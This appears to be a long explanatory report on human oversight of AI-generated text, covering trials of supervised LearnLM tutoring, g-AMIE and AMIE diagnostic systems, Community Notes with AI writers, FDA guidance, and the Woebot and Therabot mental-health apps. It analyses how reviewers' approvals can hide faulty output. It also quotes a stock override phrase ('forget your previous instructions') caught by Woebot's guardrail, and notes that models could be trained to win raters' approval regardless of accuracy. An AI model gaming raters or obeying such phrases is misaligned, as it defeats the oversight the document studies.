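It randomly assigned 91 students to receive a hint that people had written in advance for the wrong answer the student chose. This is a very simple form of answer selection, because the student's click determines the hint. The other 74 students got a text chat with one of 17 experienced teachers. For each chat, the platform randomly decided whether the teacher wrote alone or supervised LearnLM, a model Google adapted for teaching, so the same students and teachers took part in both kinds of chat.

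In a supervised chat, LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to ask one short question at a time and not give away the solution. The tutor then approved, edited or replaced each draft, and had to keep revising until they were willing to send it as their own. Students had been told that tutors might use AI, but the chat window looked the same whether or not a tutor was using it. The instructions also included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person, though how true that was depended on how closely the tutor read the drafts.

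The table gives the team's estimates, adjusted for how well students had done before the trial.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on any later try in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
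| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints on the second try, partly because a tutor can keep going until the student has worked out the answer, while a hint appears only once. Students who cancelled a chat got a hint instead, and the team counted them in the hint group. If impatient students cancelled more often, the hints look slightly worse than they are. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring, because students cancelled before they knew which one they would get.

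The next unit is a better test of learning, since the student answers its first question without help. Supervised LearnLM came out 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors alone on this measure. Under the team's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. That is encouraging, but the interval includes zero and the comparison is based on only about 700 cases.

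The difference may also have a simpler explanation. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said that students had longer conversations on average in the supervised chats, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). If the extra minutes of practice produced the gain, tutors might achieve it without AI by asking one or two more questions. But several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these when they taught alone, the trial would understate the model's benefit.

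The developers of the model and the platform ran the trial, and their public descriptions of it vary. Eedi said in a press release headline that human-in-the-loop AI tutoring "outperforms human only support". It later described the trial in a newsletter as a small first study and not definitive proof, which is a much better description.

The time savings were smaller than one might expect from the approval figures. The team couldn't measure them in the trial because tutors switched between the two kinds of chat within the same hour, so it ran a separate simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students. A supervised chat took longer, 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, but tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3. That works out to about 41 chats per hour instead of 35, at £0.86 per chat instead of £1.00. The model cost less than half a penny per chat, so almost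 all of the remaining cost was the tutor's time, and much larger savings would require less checking.

A second trial, which began in spring 2026, should give firmer results. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 students at ten schools, in which tutors again review every draft. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardized test. Two of the four groups get supervised AI, one with information about the student's past performance and one without. Comparing these two groups will test Groot's view that detailed knowledge of the student was the key to the first trial's success. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early October.

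Neither trial includes a group that used the model without supervision, so they can show whether the combination works but not how much the tutor's checking adds.

### What a high approval rate means

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts in the first trial, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The more widely quoted figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which tutors changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Every message passed through a tutor, and tutors can approve a draft without checking it properly. The trial therefore doesn't support the suggestion in FutureEd's *From the Field* that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

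The approval rate mixes two things:

approval rate = (share of good drafts × share of these approved) + (share of faulty drafts × share of these approved)

An operator who sees only the approval rate can't tell how many faulty drafts tutors are approving. Suppose 74% of drafts are good, and tutors approve all of these and none of the rest. The approval rate is 74%, and every approved message is good. Now suppose only 50% of drafts are good, and tutors approve all of these but also 48% of the faulty ones. The approval rate is again 74% (50% + 0.48 × 50%), but about a third of the approved messages are faulty. The rate also goes up if tutors get tired and check less.

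The tutors' edits give some reason to think this trial was closer to the first case. The median edit changed 59 characters, roughly a short sentence. Some very small edits also show close reading. One draft asked whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another mixed up the options "Certain" and "Impossible". A tutor only skimming for tone would probably have missed both.

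Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor described a typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for instance to greet a student the tutor had helped before. These edits needed knowledge of the student that the model lacked. A further 33.6% improved factual or contextual clarity. They affected about 310 drafts, or one in twelve of those LearnLM wrote. Most of these drafts were probably unclear or irrelevant rather than false.

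*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, and no harmful content. However, the review compared original drafts with edited ones, so it seems to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. It would not have found a false statement that a tutor approved without noticing. The five errors are therefore ones that tutors caught, and they can't be used to calculate a catch rate because the number that tutors missed is unknown. Google's own Gemini model did the first round of sorting the edits, although researchers and two tutors checked its work.

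The students' results are better evidence because they don't depend on the tutors' opinion of the drafts. If a third of the approved messages had been seriously faulty, students in supervised chats should have done worse than those with a human tutor alone, but they did at least as well. This makes widespread bad teaching unlikely, but it doesn't rule out occasional errors, since a student who gets a confusing message can ask again, and the next message often clears up the confusion. A patient who stops taking his tablets after one wrong reply may not get a correction in time.

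The conditions also favoured careful checking. The 17 tutors were qualified teachers who knew that researchers were recording their decisions, and each reviewed about 30 drafts a week on average. The maths questions had definite answers, which the platform supplied. A nurse with forty drafts to review before lunch has none of these advantages, so her hospital shouldn't assume that a 74% approval rate means the same thing there. It could find out by having a second nurse assess a random sample of drafts, including unchanged ones, without telling her which ones the first nurse approved.

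### A supervisor between the model and the adviser

Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and housing, worked with the government's Incubator for AI to develop an AI tool called Caddy. An adviser who is helping a client types a question into a chat program. Caddy searches trusted sources, including the charity's own guidance and the government's website, and writes an answer with links. The adviser can use the answer only after a supervisor has checked and approved it.

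This arrangement is draft and release between the model and the adviser. It is closer to suggestion between the adviser and the client, because the adviser still decides what to tell the client and how. The supervisor and the adviser can catch different mistakes. The supervisor knows the rules better and may notice that a benefit has changed, while the adviser knows the client and may notice that the answer wrongly assumes he lives alone.

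The arrangement also fits how the charity already worked, since less experienced advisers took difficult questions to a supervisor before Caddy existed. The supervisor now reads a proposed answer with its sources instead of only the question. That should be quicker, but it exposes the supervisor to the same anchoring as the nurse. The adviser may also check less carefully, because an answer the supervisor has approved looks settled. If each relies on the other to catch errors, two reviewers can miss more errors than a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

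### Notes that many raters approve

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a crowd instead of a single reviewer. Volunteers write Community Notes, which are short corrections or explanations that appear below misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. In July 2025, X began a pilot that also lets outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note must meet the same standard as any other before it appears publicly.

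A simple majority isn't enough, because a large political group could then approve whatever it liked. X's published method instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. From each person's past ratings, the software estimates a viewpoint, which is a number that tends to have opposite signs for people from opposing camps. It then tries to explain every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

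The last term is large when people who share a note's viewpoint like it. The note's helpfulness score is what remains after accounting for this term, and X generally shows a note if its score reaches about 0.40.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". Everyone in the first camp rates note A helpful, and everyone in the second rates it not helpful. A helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Note A stays hidden, even if the first camp is so large that 90% of all raters rated it helpful. Note B is rated helpful by 80% of each camp, so its viewpoint is 0, its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it appears.

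The default is stricter for these notes than for drafts in the nurse's inbox, because no single person can publish a note and a note that nobody rates never appears. One careless rating barely changes the result. But raters can't edit a note as a tutor edits a draft, so if a mostly good note has one wrong date, they can only approve or reject it as written.

The method also measures whether people from both camps find a note helpful, which is only indirect evidence that it is true. Raters may all believe the same plausible mistake, and a developer could train a model to write notes that raters like, accurate or not. AI systems can also write far more notes than volunteers can rate, so good notes may wait unseen while the posts they address spread. The method would be useless for a patient's question, because the patient needs an answer from someone who has looked at their record, and a hospital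 could hardly show that record to a crowd.

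## The model gathers the material and an expert makes the judgement

Before a doctor tells a patient whether to stop his tablets, she has to find out which drugs he takes, how his readings have changed and whether he has ever had a stroke. In expert interpretation, the model gathers this information and the doctor makes the decision.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and works out what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes in detail a version called g-AMIE, with "g" for guardrails. g-AMIE interviews the patient but must leave all personal advice to a physician, who reads the case afterwards.

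### How g-AMIE divides the work

Three programs, which the researchers call agents, share the work. All of them use Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The dialogue agent talks to the patient in three phases. It first asks broadly about the complaint, past illnesses, medication and family, and updates a summary of the case before each new question. Once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it moves to questions that help tell these diagnoses apart. In the last phase it reads its summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

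The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The researchers added this second check because a worried patient may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one despite its instructions.

Vedadi and colleagues count as individual medical advice any diagnosis based on an interpretation of a patient's symptoms, history or test results, and any recommendation fitted to the patient's needs. Recommendations include tests, referrals and lifestyle changes as well as drugs. The dialogue agent may therefore ask the blood-pressure patient about strokes, but it may not tell him to halve his dose or even to have a blood test.

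After the conversation, the third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts. "Subjective" is what the patient reports, "objective" is what someone has measured or observed, "assessment" is the likely diagnosis and its alternatives, and "plan" is what to do next. The agent writes the parts in this order so that it summarizes the facts before it draws conclusions. It then drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.

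The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on one screen, which the researchers designed with ten practising doctors. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

Because the patient gets no advice during the interview, no physician has to be present. The patient can answer questions at eleven at night, and the physician can read the case the next morning. Other services require faster review. At the French telehealth company Alan, for example, a doctor has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, so the service can only handle as many conversations as its doctors can follow. The delay in g-AMIE's approach makes it unsuitable for emergencies, and a physician who reads the transcript the next day has to call the patient back to ask anything the interview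 left out.

### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. An actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants aren't doctors, but they examine and treat patients, often with some supervision by a doctor. Like g-AMIE, the 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians had to withhold all individual advice and then write a note and a draft message.

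Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases on the new screen without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Result in the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Share of listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
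| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseeing physician released the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, and the actors also preferred talking to it. Its advantage in covering warning symptoms matters less than it seems, because a good clinician asks only about those that could change the decision. A language model, rather than a person, judged whether the first diagnosis was correct, although the physicians who rated the diagnoses also preferred g-AMIE's.

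The guardrail figure depends on what counts as advice. In one interview, g-AMIE told a patient that "a more detailed log" of his blood-pressure readings would be helpful. That is arguably a recommendation, but the rater found no definite advice in this or any other g-AMIE interview. A single rater judged each interview, and raters can disagree about such cases. When three raters earlier labelled 1,309 turns from other AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. Some clinicians violated the guardrail more clearly. One physician ended a chat about epilepsy drugs in pregnancy by saying he would order blood tests, which the overseeing physician had not yet approved.

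The comparison is weak evidence of how good these clinicians normally are. They usually talk to patients face to face, they had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular learn to interpret symptoms and advise as they go. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge either group. The researchers all work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

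### What the physicians' edits achieved

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases saw a clinically significant reason to change the draft message in 45% of scenarios, and often added an urgent test or advised the patient to seek a higher level of care. According to the researchers, they also reliably corrected facts that the model had made up or got wrong. Such errors can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

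Yet according to the raters, their edits to g-AMIE's diagnosis made it worse more often than better. The percentages work out to 4 scenarios in which the edits improved the diagnosis, 13 in which they made it worse and 43 in which they made no difference. Edits to the two clinician groups' diagnoses helped more often than they hurt, but they improved the diagnosis in only 12 of the physicians' scenarios and 10 of the other group's. The raters approved of the editing physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought she had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% there was too little information.

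Part of this may be regression to the mean. Ratings always contain some luck, so diagnoses with unusually high first ratings tend to score lower the second time, even if their quality hasn't changed. The physicians and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis. A busy physician may find those reasons unnecessary, but a rater or a colleague needs them to check the conclusion.

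The physicians also had an unfamiliar job and only two ways to finish it. In interviews, several complained that they couldn't contact the patient themselves or easily arrange more urgent care. Training and a better interface might therefore improve their results. For now, the study shows that a physician's approval made someone responsible for the advice, but not that it made the diagnosis more accurate.

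The evidence on time is weaker still. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing one from a human clinician, probably because there was more to read. Vedadi and colleagues also report that a review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE, and doctors work slowly when they have to type to patients, so a comparison with an ordinary visit could give a quite different result. Several physicians also found the reviewing tiring.

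### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Real patients have since used a related version of AMIE. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked an urgent-care appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. The physician they were due to see then received the transcript and a summary.

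At the end of the chat, AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and suggested that they discuss them with their doctor, so this study did not test g-AMIE's restrictions. Another physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if she saw a danger. The supervisor never stopped a chat but added something on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming. Live supervision was a sensible precaution for a first clinical study, but it took up the physician time that g-AMIE's design is meant to free.

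The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later for the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it for 88 of the 98 patients who had attended their visit, and it was first on the list for 55. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors', but considered the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they also had AMIE's notes.

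That last advantage also complicates the accuracy figure. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so their final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE was partly scored against its own output. Its accuracy was somewhat lower among the 46 patients with a confirming test, but still high, so the influence can't explain most of the result.

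The study is more useful for showing how doctors use such material. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it before the appointment, partly because staff had to email each transcript by hand. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. In interviews, they said their work had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and they compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student, which is high praise for intake notes. But a doctor who verifies notes starts from someone else's account, and the physicians who supervised the chats warned of this risk of anchoring.

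The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. The clinic had also excluded pregnant patients, mental-health complaints and emergencies, and patients needed a computer to take part, so participants were younger than usual. Google is planning a stronger test with the telemedicine company Included Health that will compare the AI with standard practice among patients from all over the United States, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The test was announced in February 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026). AMIE, which Google still calls a research system, can now hold video consultations, but again only with simulated patients, as Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) reported in August in *Advancing AMIE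 towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Approving a diagnosis or forming one

g-AMIE goes further than expert interpretation strictly requires. When the physician opens the case, the diagnosis, the plan and a message to the patient are already there. She has the authority to decide, but she may only be approving a verdict that the model has reached. For the message at least, this is draft and release with a thorough interview in front of it.

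The study doesn't show how often the physicians formed their own view. Their many edits show that they read the notes, but a physician can change half the plan without questioning the diagnosis. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians to write their own diagnoses from only the transcript and the facts. If both groups had reached the same diagnoses, the model's proposal would have saved time without influencing the physicians' judgement. If the group without the proposal had missed more, the proposal would have been valuable, but the judgement would have been largely the model's.

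The structure of the SOAP note makes such a design easy to build. A hospital could show the doctor the subjective and objective parts, ask her to enter a diagnosis, and only then reveal the assessment and plan. This would save her less time, and she might still change her mind too readily, but the hospital would have both opinions on record and could review the cases where they differed.

The material is still biased when the verdict is hidden, because the dialogue agent chooses its questions in the second phase of the interview to test its own list of diagnoses. If its leading explanation for the blood-pressure patient's dizziness is his tablets, it will ask when he takes them and whether he feels faint on standing up. It may never ask about his hearing, which could point to a problem in the inner ear. The doctor then reads a transcript full of evidence about the tablets and naturally suspects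 them.

Withholding a good verdict also has drawbacks. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in about four out of five scenarios, and the physicians' edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better. A hospital that cares only about accuracy might want its doctors to defer to such a system more. Having a doctor weigh the case herself takes some extra time and may reduce accuracy.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

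In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which helps experts without giving them a conclusion. The expert names a hypothesis, and the system shows her the evidence for and against it. She can then ask about another hypothesis or compare the two. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't need to recommend any.

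A doctor might first ask about stopping the patient's tablets completely, then about halving the dose. For each option, the system would show her which facts in his record support it and which count against it. If the system made an ordinary recommendation instead, it would choose the option and then explain its choice, so she would mostly see reasons to agree.

One way to calculate how much each fact counts is the *weight of evidence*:

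weight of a fact = log (how common the fact is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that the patient's blood pressure will stay normal without tablets (the numbers are invented). Of the patients whose pressure did stay normal, 60% had been taking a single drug, compared with 30% of the others. The ratio is 2, so the weight is +1 in base-2 logarithms, and taking only one drug supports the hypothesis. But his pressure was close to the limit even with tablets, as it was for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. That ratio is one quarter, so the weight is −2, and this is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the single drug is for it.

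If the two facts are independent of each other within each group, their weights add up to −1, which halves the odds that the hypothesis is true. Software could do this sum, add the starting odds and print a probability, but that would again give the doctor a verdict. If it shows the weights separately, she can notice that a high reading came from a faulty device and ignore it. The software should also show where evidence is lacking. Most of the studies excluded patients with a past stroke, so there is no reliable weight for one, and an empty line could look as if the stroke didn't matter.

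Experiments have given mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a system based on weights of evidence and compared it with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People made more accurate decisions with the evidence and relied less on the AI. But they were also slightly more likely than people given recommendations to reject the AI's help when they should have used it. Lower reliance usually has this drawback. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, people who follow it less often will avoid some of its 20 errors but also reject some of its 80 correct answers.

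A second test that year had discouraging results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who received evidence for and against made no better decisions than others and took longer, although they didn't find the task more demanding. Many only skimmed the evidence. The two experiments used different systems, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Evidence may well help people who study it, but a design can't force them to. The researchers still consider the idea promising and want to see it tried in specific professions and with higher stakes.

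Experts in a real clinic could behave differently in either direction, because they know enough to use the evidence and are accountable for the result, but they also have other patients waiting. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to images of skin lesions, with a tool that shows users the evidence for and against several diagnoses. The paper presents the tool as a demonstration, and a trial would need to measure how long dermatologists take with it and how many cancers they miss.

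### Similar cases for pathologists

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under the microscope, have long compared difficult samples with pictures in an atlas or with cases they remember. Software can do this search for them. It turns each image into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers used to represent a text's meaning, and finds earlier images with similar lists. The pathologist marks a region of the new sample, looks at the matches and their diagnoses, and decides whether they are comparable. Some muftis similarly use AI to collect earlier opinions before they rule on a question.

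Google researchers described such a tool, called SMILY, in 2019. Its main difficulty was that two images can be similar in many ways. A pathologist may want samples with the same gland arrangement, while the software returns samples with the same stain colour. The team therefore added controls that let pathologists select part of an image, pick good examples from the results, or ask for more or less of a particular feature. In tests, pathologists found the results more useful with these controls, and their diagnoses were no less accurate. They also trusted the software more, which is an advantage only if the software is reliable. Some used the controls to find out whether a strange result was the software's mistake or their own.

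An earlier case is easier to check than a probability, because the pathologist can see whether the two tissues match. But a set of cases can also suggest a diagnosis, as when nine of the ten nearest matches were cancer. Whether that should influence her depends on the collection. One drawn mostly from cancer patients will return many cancers for almost any image, and rare diseases may be missing. The software should therefore show what the collection contains and, ideally, the closest matches with a different diagnosis.

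### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether software informs a professional or decides for her has legal consequences. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its developer to prove that it is safe and effective. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the FDA revised twice in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

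The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information that professionals discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

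For this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which facts about the individual patient it used or lacked. In one of the agency's examples, a program ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies. It meets the condition because the doctor gets the full studies, learns which best match her patient, and sees each drug's warnings. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments in the same way but shows none of this, so it is a device, even though its rankings could be equally good.

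The test resembles Baum and Laux's question of whether a person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. It concerns what the software makes possible, not what the doctor does. The FDA does take automation bias into account, and excludes software for urgent decisions because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a proper review. A heavy workload can also leave a doctor without enough time. The agency cites a single conference paper from 2004 for the claim that urgency makes the bias worse. Lawyers at Covington point out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it still hasn't explained which decisions are "time-critical".

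The new guidance also loosens the limits on single recommendations. Previously, the law firm Hooper Lundy notes, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments. Now the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of the agency's examples, the alternatives are highly improbable, so the software suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a professional reviews and finalizes it. But the software itself has to determine that the alternatives are improbable, and a doctor who sees only one diagnosis has little reason to think of another.

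g-AMIE's note looks a lot like that example, and the transcript beside it would help a physician to check the facts. It is less clear that she could review how the model got from the facts to the diagnosis. A language model can write out its reasoning, but in the Boston study AMIE grew more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not it was right. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that showing doctors this reasoning would probably not improve their diagnoses.

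These rules sometimes favour designs that leave less to the expert. A tool that finds similar tissue samples has to process medical images, so it would probably count as a device even if it never suggested a diagnosis, while a text-based tool that names one disease might be exempt. Software that gives its recommendations directly to patients is also a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A developer can therefore avoid much of the regulation by sending the same advice to a doctor first, and has good reason to do so even if the doctor will rarely have time to review it.

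## Scripted and live output compared

A service that answers thousands of people a day can't pay a professional to read every reply. Without that review, the developer has to decide how much of the text people should write in advance and how much a model may generate live. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from mental-health apps, which people use at any hour and sometimes when they are most distressed.

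### Reading everything in advance, or answering anything

Scripts let a hospital's doctors vet every text in advance, and they also make complaints easier to investigate. Staff can usually repeat the exchange and see why the software picked the text the patient read. With live output, staff can look up what the patient read, but the model may answer differently when they repeat the exchange.

A doctor who has read every text in a scripted program hasn't checked every conversation the texts can form. If the program has ten turns and chooses among three texts at each, the doctor can read all 30 in an afternoon, but they combine into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conversations. In some of these, a cheerful message might follow news of a death.

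Live output is harder to check because testers can only take samples. If a share *p* of all replies is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in *n* random replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if testers read 3,000 replies and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are faulty. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day could still send nearly 100 faulty ones. The result also applies only to the version of the model the testers used and to users like those in the test.

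Live output's main advantage is that it can handle questions no writer foresaw. A model can also use a patient's own words for his dizziness and ask what he means when he is vague. A script that doesn't fit can do harm, because a distressed person who gets an irrelevant reply may give up on the service. In the Eedi maths trial, pre-written hints did worse than tutoring by chat, although a teacher approved every chat message.

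Whether a scripted answer saves staff time depends on how often people ask the question. In an invented example, a doctor needs two hours to write and check a scripted answer and half an hour a year to keep it current, while a nurse needs two minutes to check a live draft. The script saves time if the hospital uses it more than 60 times in the first year and more than 15 times in each later year. This favours scripts for common questions and live drafts for rare ones. If the hospital sends live replies unread, it saves the nurse's two minutes too, and its main work is testing each new version of the model and dealing with any harm the errors do.

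A model can also draft a script. Once a doctor has corrected the draft and finalized the wording, it is scripted output like any other. She can spend a day on the corrections because no patient is waiting.

### The Woebot trial

Woebot was a phone app that taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and question the thoughts that lower their mood. Users typed to a friendly character that told them it was neither a human nor a therapist. In March 2024, the app's developer, Woebot Health, said that its writers, working with clinical experts, developed all the text that users saw.

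By then the company had tested what generated text would add. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in autumn 2023 in which 160 American adults used a cut-down version of the product for two weeks. A random 81 got generated text, and the other 79 got the same features with scripts. Participants didn't know which version they had. Both versions asked how the user felt and why, and checked whether they had interpreted the answers correctly. They then offered an exercise in rewriting negative thoughts or, if the user was in a good mood, a gratitude journal.

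The generative version had guardrails. One classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, looked for signs of danger. Another steered users back to the exercise if they typed gibberish or commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The model was instructed not to diagnose or give medical advice, and software checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before the user saw it. Testers had tried the system beforehand by playing 42 invented characters.

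| Result | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the program at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that users confirmed the program had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

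By users' own account, the generative version was much better at understanding what they told it. The program restated the user's problem and asked whether it had got it right, and the researchers counted how often users agreed. In one published example, a user who was depressed after a stressful day answered "pretty much". Some users may have agreed out of politeness, but that should have raised the agreement rate for both versions.

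Better understanding didn't make people more satisfied with the program or more attached to it. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, suggested possible reasons on Woebot Health's website. A program that asks "Am I hearing you correctly?" may seem caring even when it has guessed wrong. The exercises also depend mainly on the user's own thinking, so the program doesn't need to understand everything. She added that both groups reported fewer symptoms, with no difference between them, but the published article gives no symptom scores.

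People may have had more exchanges in the scripted version because they enjoyed it more, or because they had to explain themselves again after a wrong guess. They averaged about 27 exchanges per session with scripts and 25 with generated text, so most of the gap comes from people opening the app more often.

After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the preset rules against medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and off-topic answers. However, they considered four replies undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed in Spanish. The fourth answered a user who said only that they felt "hungover" by suggesting that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A clinician would be unlikely to approve that sentence for an app for people with low mood, some of whom may drink too much. The preset rules therefore didn't cover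 everything that could go wrong.

Even for those faults, finding none in 2,207 replies doesn't rule out a rate of up to about 1 in 740. The uncertainty is larger than that figure suggests, because the replies involved only 81 people and replies to the same person tend to be alike.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest difference between the versions. With groups of this size, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

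2.8 × √(1/81 + 1/79) ≈ 0.44

That would be a large difference between two versions of one app. Campellone and colleagues didn't design the trial to test for differences, and they reported only descriptive figures. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the study and keeps the data confidential.

The "generative" version may also have been mostly scripted. Its 2,207 generated replies come to about 27 per participant, while participants averaged 267 exchanges. If each exchange contained one reply from the program, only about a tenth of the replies were generated live. This may help explain why about two thirds of each group believed they had the generative version. The main model, text-davinci-003, dates from 2022 and was far weaker than current models. The trial is good evidence that a company can add some generated text to a scripted program without upsetting its users, but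 it is little evidence about a program that generates every reply.

### Therabot and its human monitors

Therabot, a research program supported by Dartmouth College, relies much more on generated text. In a randomized trial published in 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group was prompted to chat with Therabot daily for four weeks and could keep using it for another four, while the other group waited for access. Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks. Nearly everyone in that group used the program, for an average of about six hours.

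However, a human monitored every interaction and intervened if a response was harmful or not supported by evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), which summarizes an Associated Press report. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested supervised live output and does not show what would have happened in those 28 situations without a supervisor.

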